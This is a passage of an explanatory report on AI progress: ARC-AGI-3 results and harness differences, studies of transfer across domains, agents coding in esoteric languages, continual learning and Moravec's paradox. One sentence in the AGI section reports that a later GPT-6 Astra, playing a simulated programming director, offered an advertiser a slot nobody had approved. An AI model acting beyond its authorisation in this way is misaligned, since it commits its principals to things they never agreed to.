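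Scores rose quickly over the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second harness, at maximum reasoning effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

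Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In a game with parts that lengthen and shorten, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. In another game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other models have written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and compact. Astra's notes also recorded how the parts of a game interacted, which the May models had often failed to work out.

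In a separate run, Astra could write and execute programs. For a maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no computer or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize doesn't treat this run as a fair comparison.

### What the two harnesses measure

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see its past moves and any brief notes it wrote, but once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages. OpenAI complained in July that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out each game afresh on every turn. When the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

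ARC Prize had a good reason for using a bare harness. In early tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such scores partly measure the ingenuity of the harness's builders. This objection applies much less to OpenAI's settings, because they contain no advice about games and the company also uses them in its ordinary products. The foundation now publishes both scores.

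The higher score better indicates whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as people do, because people in the study also kept their train of thought from one move to the next. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. It also shows how well a model decides what to write down, which matters in long jobs.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's role. Settings similar to those behind Astra's 99.9% raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, and on the easier public games, so most of the remaining improvement must have come from the model. TNW's point about memory has stronger support. With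 its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness that preserved its state, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of its 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus the bonus. At their success rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per completed game, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. These fees are a fairer comparison than the energy a brain uses, which ARC Prize estimates would cost 0.6 cents as electricity for a 90-minute session. Astra's price also has to cover chips, staff and any profit.

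### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim it is AGI, and says it warned at launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Their rules and goals are fixed, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

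This is a sound reason for caution. A later version of Astra played the simulated programming director that offered an advertiser a slot nobody had approved. Playing cd82 doesn't test for this kind of error, because no key-press in it needs a colleague's permission. However, the argument supports only the conclusion that AGI remains unproved. As Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Before Astra, ARC Prize had called its human results the "receipt" for the claim that AGI did not exist, but those results can no longer support that claim.

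Chollet reviewed the foundation's assessment before it appeared. In February he had written that he expected models to saturate the test in "about one year", and that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it directly, according to posts quoted in a Hacker News thread under intenex. Astra saturated it in less than seven months. OpenAI states that its harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement does not cover training, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from preparation for the test.

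Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the results that the foundation published on 4 December, which the table sets beside the earlier ones.

| Model | Tested (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
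| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | – |

Much smaller systems have improved as well. In the foundation's competition, entries must run on a single graphics processor without internet access. The leading entry in June scored 1.21%, and the winner in December scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, without updating its weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, several of them made for this test. The agent had not seen the hidden games but had been prepared for their format, so its score is weaker evidence of general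 adaptation than a similar score from a model without that preparation.

The same competition ended the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Four teams scored above 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

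## Carrying skill from one domain to another

ARC Prize deliberately chose games that had little in common, so a high score shows that a system can learn a new game, but not that learning one thing helps it with the next. People rarely start a job without any relevant skills. A bookkeeper who moves into payroll already knows arithmetic and spreadsheets, and is in the habit of checking totals.

Transfer usually means doing better at one task because you have learned another. It is near when the tasks are similar, such as driving a car and driving a van. It is far when they share only a method or an abstract structure, as when a chess player's habit of considering the opponent's replies helps in a negotiation. Transfer can also be negative, when learning one task makes you worse at another. For example, British pedestrians in Paris tend to look the wrong way before crossing the road.

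A good score on the second task doesn't prove transfer, because the earlier training may have already included that task (coverage). A Spanish speaker who reads Italian well may have been helped by Spanish, or may have studied Italian at school. Researchers can ask people what they have studied, or teach the first task to only half of a group and compare the halves on the second.

Coverage in the training data is much harder to rule out for an LLM. Companies seldom publish their training data, and a search for exact copies of a test question would miss passages that express the same idea in other words. The cleanest check would be to train a second model without any text on the subject and see how much worse it does. For a frontier model, that would mean deciding which of billions of pages count as biology, for example, and then repeating a very expensive training run.

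### Training in one field and testing in another

With small open models, researchers can at least control the last stage of training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. They collected problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and reading tables. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model for each field, on 3,000 problems from that field, and another copy on all 18,000. They then tested every copy in all six fields.

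The model improved substantially at maths, programming and science even when the training came from other fields, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables without training in those fields. The copy trained on all six fields did about as well in each as the copy trained on that field alone, and sometimes better, so the fields hardly interfered with one another.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a great deal of maths, code and science, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that almost any reinforcement learning may help the model use what it learned from that data. They cite other researchers who raised Qwen's maths scores with random or even incorrect rewards. A model can't learn any maths from random rewards, so a rise in its maths score after training on logic puzzles or tables may have little to do with what it practised. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody outside the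 company that trained Qwen can check how much of each field the pretraining data contained.

One way to test whether training has given a model a new ability is to let the original and trained versions answer each question many times, counting it as solved if any answer is right. If the original catches up with enough tries, the training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. On a maths competition, the original version of the smaller model caught up at 64 tries. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the trained models reached solutions that the originals did not. Three other models built on the smaller Qwen2.5 and trained mainly in maths or science scored 1% or less on these puzzles. The version that Cheng and colleagues trained on all their data, which included such puzzles, scored 39.4%.

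They also found negative transfer. The smaller model scored 21.7% on a difficult maths competition when trained only on harder maths problems, compared with 15.8% when trained on mixed problems. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the copy trained on harder problems scored 73.1%, compared with 82.3% for the other copy. Its HumanEval accuracy had dropped sharply after about 100 training steps, so training on hard problems was damaging a skill the model had earlier in the run.

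A method may transfer more easily than knowledge of a subject. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to write and run short Python programs by training only on maths problems. Its average on three broader tests, which included graduate-level science, rose from 38.7% to 53.2%. Part of the gain probably came from learning to operate the tool, because before this training, access to Python had lowered the model's score on a standard maths test from 51.9% to 18.0%. But the trained model also beat the original model working without Python, which averaged 44.7% on the broader tests. Some transfer of method is plausible, since a program that solves an equation is as useful in chemistry as in maths.

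### Protein design by a general-purpose model

Protein research is a more distant field, where companies have usually relied on specialised models. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes one such model, GPT-4b micro, which the company built and trained on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. General-purpose models can now do some of this work too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at protein-design workflows and at reproducing published AI tools for biology.

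If specialised models propose the protein sequences, the general model chooses the tools, runs them and interprets the results, but doesn't invent the proteins itself. That is a useful skill, but to measure what it adds, researchers would have to compare the resulting proteins with those the specialised models produce alone.

SecureBio's result is evidence of versatility, since OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.6 Sol specifically for biology. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because general-purpose models are trained on a lot of biology, and testing the finished model can't show how much of its performance comes from that training rather than from everything else.

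### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming offers a better test, because researchers can keep the problem the same and change only the language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests five models on 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in five esoteric languages. Programmers invented these languages mostly as jokes or puzzles. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Programs in Shakespeare read like plays. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. To add one cell to the next, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, meaning "until this cell is zero, subtract one from it, step right, add one there and step back".

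All five esoteric languages can in principle express any program that Python can. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, given the full documentation, the best results ranged from 0% in Whitespace to 11.2% in Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid. Adding three solved examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average, and no model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter.

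Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to unfamiliarity. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they counted public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub instead, and found 684,596 tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. But the rarer languages are also difficult by design, and the study didn't test human programmers. Someone who knows Python well and has just read the Brainfuck manual would probably also do badly if they had to write whole programs without running them.

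The follow-up study suggests the working conditions mattered at least as much as the rarity of the languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), agents worked on the same problems in four of the languages, but could edit files, run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. The two studies had two models in common.

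| Share of 80 problems solved (%) | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one reply | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4, five tries with error messages | 0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, one reply | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5, five tries with error messages | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 as an agent | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

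GPT-5.4 solved none of the Whitespace problems in March and all of them in June, although the language was no more common on GitHub by then. Scarce training data therefore can't by itself explain the earlier failure. The two agents also performed very differently, even though they score almost the same on a well-known test of fixing faults in Python projects.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing the language directly. To add two whole numbers in Brainfuck, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that tracked the memory cells and generated the Brainfuck code. The resulting 24,500-character program added the numbers digit by digit and passed every test. Opus kept these Python routines and built on them. In one session it found least common multiples by combining its earlier routines for multiplication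 and greatest common divisors, a modest example of near transfer within a single job.

Sharma and colleagues then required the agents to write Brainfuck themselves. GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, a loss of 63 percentage points, and Opus dropped from 64 to 27. The researchers enforced this by removing the agents' command line, so some of the loss may have come from being unable to use it for other purposes, such as checking results. The agents kept most of their advantage when they were allowed JavaScript or Rust instead of Python.

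This fits the definition of positive transfer very well, because the agents did far better in an unfamiliar language by using their ability to program in a familiar one. It could still be called a failure of transfer, since agents that were superb in Python couldn't write most of the programs directly in Brainfuck. But human programmers do much the same when they use a compiler to translate a convenient language into the awkward instructions a processor needs. The agents also had to learn how Brainfuck behaves, or their Python programs would have produced nonsense. The ban measures fluency in the new language rather than transfer, and the agents were much weaker at that.

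Sharma and colleagues gave a weaker agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, written advice based on Opus's approach, but it still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems. When they also gave it a small library of working Python helpers, which contained no solved problems, it solved 64, so it had apparently lacked the skill to build such tools itself. The weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, improved only from four to seven with the library, apparently because it lacked the skill to use the tools.

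The agents' training data may explain part of their success. Programmers have published compilers that produce Brainfuck, and the data may include some of them. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages were rare in the training data, with about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files in a large collection of public code. They propose inventing a new language for future tests, which would remove most of this doubt.

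### Levers and doors

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenLock experiment, which put four models in virtual rooms with seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, a model pushes two levers and then tries the door. Three combinations open it, and the model has 30 attempts to find them all. In some rooms, one particular lever has to come first and any of three others can follow. In the rest, any of three levers can come first, but the second is always the same. The positions and colours change from room to room, so only the structure of the combinations carries over.

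The comparison with people uses a 2018 experiment. The table gives the average number of attempts without and with experience of a similar room.

| | Without experience | With experience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% fewer |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% fewer |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% fewer |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 11% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 11% more |

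Only people and Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount. People also found their first solution sooner, after 5.0 attempts on average instead of 9.0, while no model became significantly faster at finding its first. Gemini improved after its first solution, needing 1.1 attempts to find the second, down from 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract structure into a new room and use it immediately, whereas models have to solve the room once before they can apply what they know.

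The models had less room to improve, since three of the four started well ahead of people. Finding three solutions takes at least three attempts, so Gemini could have saved at most about six attempts, while the average person could have saved nearly 18. Even with experience, people needed almost twice as many attempts as Gemini.

Another difference is that people had explored the earlier rooms and found the solutions themselves, whereas the models had only read a list of solutions to a room they had never tried. This matters most for the first solution, because a player who knows that one lever has to come first still can't tell which of the seven it is. That knowledge is much more useful after a success, when the player can keep the first lever and change the second. People's early gain may therefore come partly from practice with the game, such as learning to notice which levers move, which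 the models didn't have. A fairer test would let the models play the earlier rooms too.

Other results suggest that the models' grasp of the structure was patchy. GPT-5.2 found all three solutions in every room with a fixed first lever, but in only two-thirds of the rooms with a fixed second lever. Claude did better in the second kind. People succeeded 65% of the time in both kinds, less often than most of the models.

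### Can a network apply a rule to anything?

The lever rooms are a small case of an old dispute about neural networks. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that certain abilities come as a set. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They explained this by proposing that the mind uses rules to build thoughts from parts, so anyone who has the parts and the rule can form both thoughts. A neural network might represent each sentence as a separate pattern, and nothing in its design guarantees that a network that learns one will understand the other.

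Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had met this challenge. They trained a small network on many miniature languages. In one, "dax" might stand for a red disc, "fep" for a blue one and "blicket" for saying the previous word three times. After seeing that "dax blicket" means three red discs, the network was about as good as people at working out phrases with words it had never seen next to "blicket".

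Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same network with 100 new phrases that used the same rules. They tried each phrase with every pairing of words and colours, though the choice of pairing should make no difference. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

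It was also limited to the lengths it had seen in training. Its training rules produced between two and eight discs, and it could learn to repeat a disc eight times but not nine times or once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably handle that length, whereas a person who understands "three times" and "five times" has no trouble with "four times".

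They didn't test people on the new phrases, so we can only guess how far people would beat the network, though it's safe to guess that they would at repeating a disc four times. Their conclusion that current general-purpose networks don't behave systematically goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one small design with a fixed vocabulary of invented words and colours. An agent that can write a Python program to repeat something nine times isn't limited in the same way.

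Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar weakness in small language models. They trained three models on puzzles like those in the first ARC test, then tested them on puzzles with the same rules but different grid sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though this is about the smallest change a test of transfer could involve.

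Goodale and Mascarenhas also raise an objection that no test result could resolve. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why human minds always behave systematically. They never denied that a network could, but a network that gets every phrase right after enough training doesn't explain why human minds always do. This is a fair criticism of Lake and Baroni, who presented their work as an answer to the original challenge. It matters less for judging what machines can do, because a network that handled every new phrase correctly would be just as useful without the explanation.

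## Learning from little data and remembering it

The systems that now match people on unfamiliar games needed far more training than any person gets. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard 100 million by the age of fourteen, years after becoming fluent. A large language model is trained on trillions of words before its release. People also keep improving at a job for years, whereas a model with fixed weights retains nothing from its work unless the software around it supplies the information again. For this reason, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage.

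This objection combines a claim about data efficiency (how much a learner gains from each example) with one about continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing what was there before). A system could have either without the other. A model might learn English from as few words as a child hears, yet stop learning once released. Another might update itself every night but need ten thousand corrections to learn each lesson.

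### How much text a model needs

Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Ten trillion words is 100,000 times as many as 100 million, and the child would need about 1.4 million years to hear them. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast puts the gap at a factor of a million, which would require either that the model train on 100 trillion words or that the child hear only 10 million. The ratio depends on the assumptions, but it is enormous in both cases.

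The ratio overstates the difference, because the model learns much that no child does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that a model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and low-pass filters. A fairer comparison would train the model on only as many words as a child encounters and test it only on language.

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller track. The tests concentrate on grammar, and the organisers of the first round reported that its winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Learning grammar therefore takes far less text than companies use, but this doesn't show that 100 million words could produce a model that also programs and does accounts. Only 39% of the first round's text was plausible input for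 a child, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 round.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's systems need too much data to count as truly intelligent. In September 2026 he told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet. It would be more compact than people and would have "read far less than us", yet it would learn and reason better. No person meets that standard, so a machine could fall short of it and still learn as efficiently as people do, but current models don't learn that efficiently in training.

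### What evolution could have supplied

Amodei accepts that there is a gap. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a model starts from random weights, while a brain starts with regions already connected to its inputs and outputs, so he places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. On this view, comparing pretraining with a single childhood leaves out evolution, which did most of the human training.

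One counter-reply is that the genome is too small to store much knowledge. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. At six bytes per word, 100 million words take up another 600 megabytes. A person's genes and childhood language together come to less than 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 60,000 gigabytes for ten trillion words. The genome also has to describe the liver. (The sum leaves out everything a child sees, which helps in learning what words refer to, but children born blind learn to speak too.)

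A genome could still hold an excellent learning method, since the programs that train language models are far smaller than 775 megabytes. This defends Amodei's reply, but if evolution found a way to learn a language from 100 million words and engineers have found nothing as good, then the objection was right about data efficiency.

Inefficient training may not matter much in practice. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay sets out the argument that training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions, so the model's efficiency at learning within a session is what matters. Models already do well at this. Gemini needed fewer attempts than people to open the doors in the lever rooms, and Astra usually needed fewer actions than people in the ARC games. But training efficiency matters where little data exists. An employer who wants a model to write letters in the firm's style might have only forty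 corrected drafts to train it on.

### Why new training erases old skill

Training a model on those corrections could make it remember them, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the concept to research from 1989. Old and new skills share the same weights, as AI Engineer explains, so a change that reduces errors on new cases can increase them on old ones.

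A network with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show this. Suppose its output is a·x + b·y.

1. In the old task, x = 1 and y = 1, and the right answer is 2. Training has settled on a = 1 and b = 1, which gives 2.
2. In the new task, x = 1 and y = 0, and the right answer is 3. The network gives 1.
3. Only a affects this output, so training on the new task raises a to 3 and leaves b alone.
4. On the old task, the network now gives 3 + 1 = 4.

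The network could do both tasks with a = 3 and b = −1. Training on a mixture of the two would find those weights. Training on the new task alone doesn't, because errors on the old task no longer affect the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says this is why engineers have generally trained networks on mixed data. People learn most things in sequence, and they forget too, but usually gradually. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, gives the example of its writer, who passed calculus twelve years ago and expects to fail it now.

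To reduce forgetting, researchers can mix stored examples of old tasks into the new training (replay), penalise changes to weights that mattered before (regularisation), or freeze the old weights and add new ones. Replay requires keeping the old data, which isn't always feasible. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) analyses Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produced too many sensor readings to store and retrain on. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. However, the models only predict maintenance needs, so each new configuration was much more like the old ones than processing payroll is like handling customer complaints.

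A network that trains for long enough can also lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues kept networks learning by continually resetting a small fraction of their least-used units to random values. One of the colleagues, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His claim is a forecast, because the experiments used image classification and reinforcement-learning problems and didn't include large language models. A complete cure may not be desirable, since Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* reports research arguing that a system has to forget some information to keep learning.

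### An agent's second month

An agent can also remember things without changing its weights. Suppose an agent handles invoices and customer emails for a small firm, adding 30,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) to its history each day. On day three, the manager mentions that a supplier called Harlow quotes prices per dozen. During the first month, the manager also rewrites forty of the agent's emails without saying why. In the second month, an invoice from Harlow and an email from an angry customer arrive.

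| Arrangement | How it works | The Harlow invoice | The angry customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model reads its whole history at every step | Correct until the history outgrows the window | It can imitate the forty rewrites while they still fit |
| Written notes | The agent keeps a file, which the harness loads every day | Correct if the agent wrote the rule down | It follows whatever lesson it managed to put into words |
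| Retrieval | The harness searches an archive for passages that resemble the current task | Correct, because a search for "Harlow" finds the remark | It sees emails on similar subjects, which may not contain the relevant lesson |
| Weight updates | Engineers train the model on the first month's work | Uncertain, because the remark occurred only once | It may have picked up the manager's style, at some risk to other skills |

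A window of a million tokens would be full after 33 working days, in the middle of the second month. If Harlow starts pricing items individually, notes are easier to correct than a network's weights, because deleting a line from a file is much easier than finding and removing one fact from the weights.

### The argument about learning on the job

The best-known case for treating continual learning as the decisive gap comes from Patel (2025), who had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. His argument runs roughly like this:

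1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements.
2. Models can't do this, so users are stuck with the abilities a model has at release.
3. So without continual learning, models can't replace most employees, however capable they are on the first day.

Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by making each student leave after the first mistake and giving the next student a written account of what went wrong. No account would be good enough to teach someone to play. He gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as a person by 2032. If progress stopped in 2025, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear.

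The analogy assumes that every student is a beginner. A capable model with a page of notes is more like a professional saxophonist reading about how a particular band plays. The notes can be enough when the job requires skills the model already has and some facts specific to that job, but not when it requires a skill the model lacks.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed premise 2 in a comment on the essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking.

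Amodei doubts that the gap is decisive. He told Patel that a million tokens of context can amount to days of human learning, and that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the code is a written record of the work. How far other jobs share this advantage depends on how much of an experienced employee's knowledge is, or could be, written down. Amodei expects an AI video editor to learn an employer's taste by studying past interviews and edits and by asking staff questions. He gave roughly even odds that, within one to three years, one would match a human editor with six months' experience.

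Others also expect better memory tools to be enough. Interconnects calls Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes replacing weight updates with long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation. Sutton disagrees. He argues in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) that true intelligence needs agents that learn continually, and he has since said that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded a company to build continually learning agents, so he and Amodei both have a commercial interest in the answer. Ben Goertzel tried Astra for Musser's article and found that it only did faster what he could do himself. The article also counts an inability to keep learning among the faults of current models.

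In December 2025, Patel noted that AI companies were training models to use browsers and Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. Amodei answers that the training is meant to make models generalise rather than to cover every tool, just as training on a wide range of text gave GPT-2 abilities that GPT-1 lacked. Even a fast learner benefits from preparation, which is why firms prefer to hire bookkeepers who already know Excel.

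### What the tests found

To measure learning separately from ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each agent with and without its memory of earlier tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that gives some prices in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of its memories become wrong. The measure is

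gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves with memory, so one that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain over six fields, 25.4%, with its full history in the context window. It gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, 20.2% with a retrieval tool and 7.8% with a notepad. Agents often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback. No people took the test, so it doesn't measure how far these agents, all from April 2026 or earlier, fall short of a new employee.

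*SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that instructions derived from an agent's own experience helped most on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure and could lower performance on open-ended tasks.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to ordinary employment. It has 120 sequences of five linked assignments from 89 professional roles, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.67% of the assignments and finished 28 sequences, with one chance to revise failed work. It passed the first assignment in 103 sequences, the second in 68, the third in 47 and the fourth in 40. Of the sequences that reached each of the last four assignments, it passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. Its success rate didn't steadily decline, though the sequences that got further may have been easier. The overall score is low mostly because failing one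 assignment rules out passing the later ones. The experiment didn't compare the agents with one whose memory was wiped, so it doesn't show how much they learned.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of notes with weight updates. Agents worked through 200 grid puzzles based on 25 rules, and each rule recurred with new grids. They received one penalty point for every wrong answer or extra example, and 16 for a failure. Afterwards, the researchers froze each agent and tested it on the same rules and on 100 unseen ones. The table shows how much lower the penalties were for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, than for the same system without memory.

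| What the system kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | Nothing measurable | Nothing measurable |
| The examples it had paid for | 37% | Nothing measurable |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert guidance for both | 34% | Nothing measurable |
| Weights trained to imitate the stronger model | 57% | 29% |

Some of the trouble with notes came from the surrounding system, which is consistent with the view in Interconnects. The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, had written down a rule for every puzzle, but its harness displayed only six entries, chosen before the next puzzle was known. The display included the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. When the researchers told the model to store and reuse a tested program for each puzzle, it saved 74% on familiar rules.

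The results on unseen rules favour Patel, because only weight training made the model better at new puzzles. After training, it solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 in a simpler setup without one. The method also needs a stronger model to imitate, so it can't be used to improve the best model in the world. Most of the runs used fairly small models on the easiest ARC puzzles.

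### What deployed systems keep

*How we teach AI models* explains that commercial systems still rely mainly on written notes, usually files of rules and procedures. Companies also study how people use a model and train it further on the problems they find. A lesson from one customer can therefore eventually reach the model's weights, but only if the company selects it, and then every customer gets it.

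Some developers want to give each workplace its own model weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram describes its models as "always training" and aims to build the context of a particular job into them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such methods may be closer than most people assume. Lenton and colleagues warn that what a shared model keeps from one user could reach another, so if these methods work, firms will have to decide whose experience a shared model may learn from.

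## Seeing, moving and handling the physical world

The tests of learning and memory so far have used text, code or small coloured grids. A new employee in a restaurant or a warehouse also has to find things, pick them up and put them in the right place. People do this so easily that they seldom think of it as a skill.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers now use "Moravec's paradox" to mean that tasks people find effortless are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people struggle to do in their heads but computers could do in the 1950s. People can easily draw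 a box around each cat in a photograph, but programs couldn't do it as well until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine animals' ability to see and move, which now works without conscious effort. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people are bad at reasoning and very good at walking, but they misjudge which is harder.

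The other explanation is a lack of data. Language models learn from text that people have already put online. There is no comparable record of how people move their fingers when they open a jar, because nobody needs to write it down.

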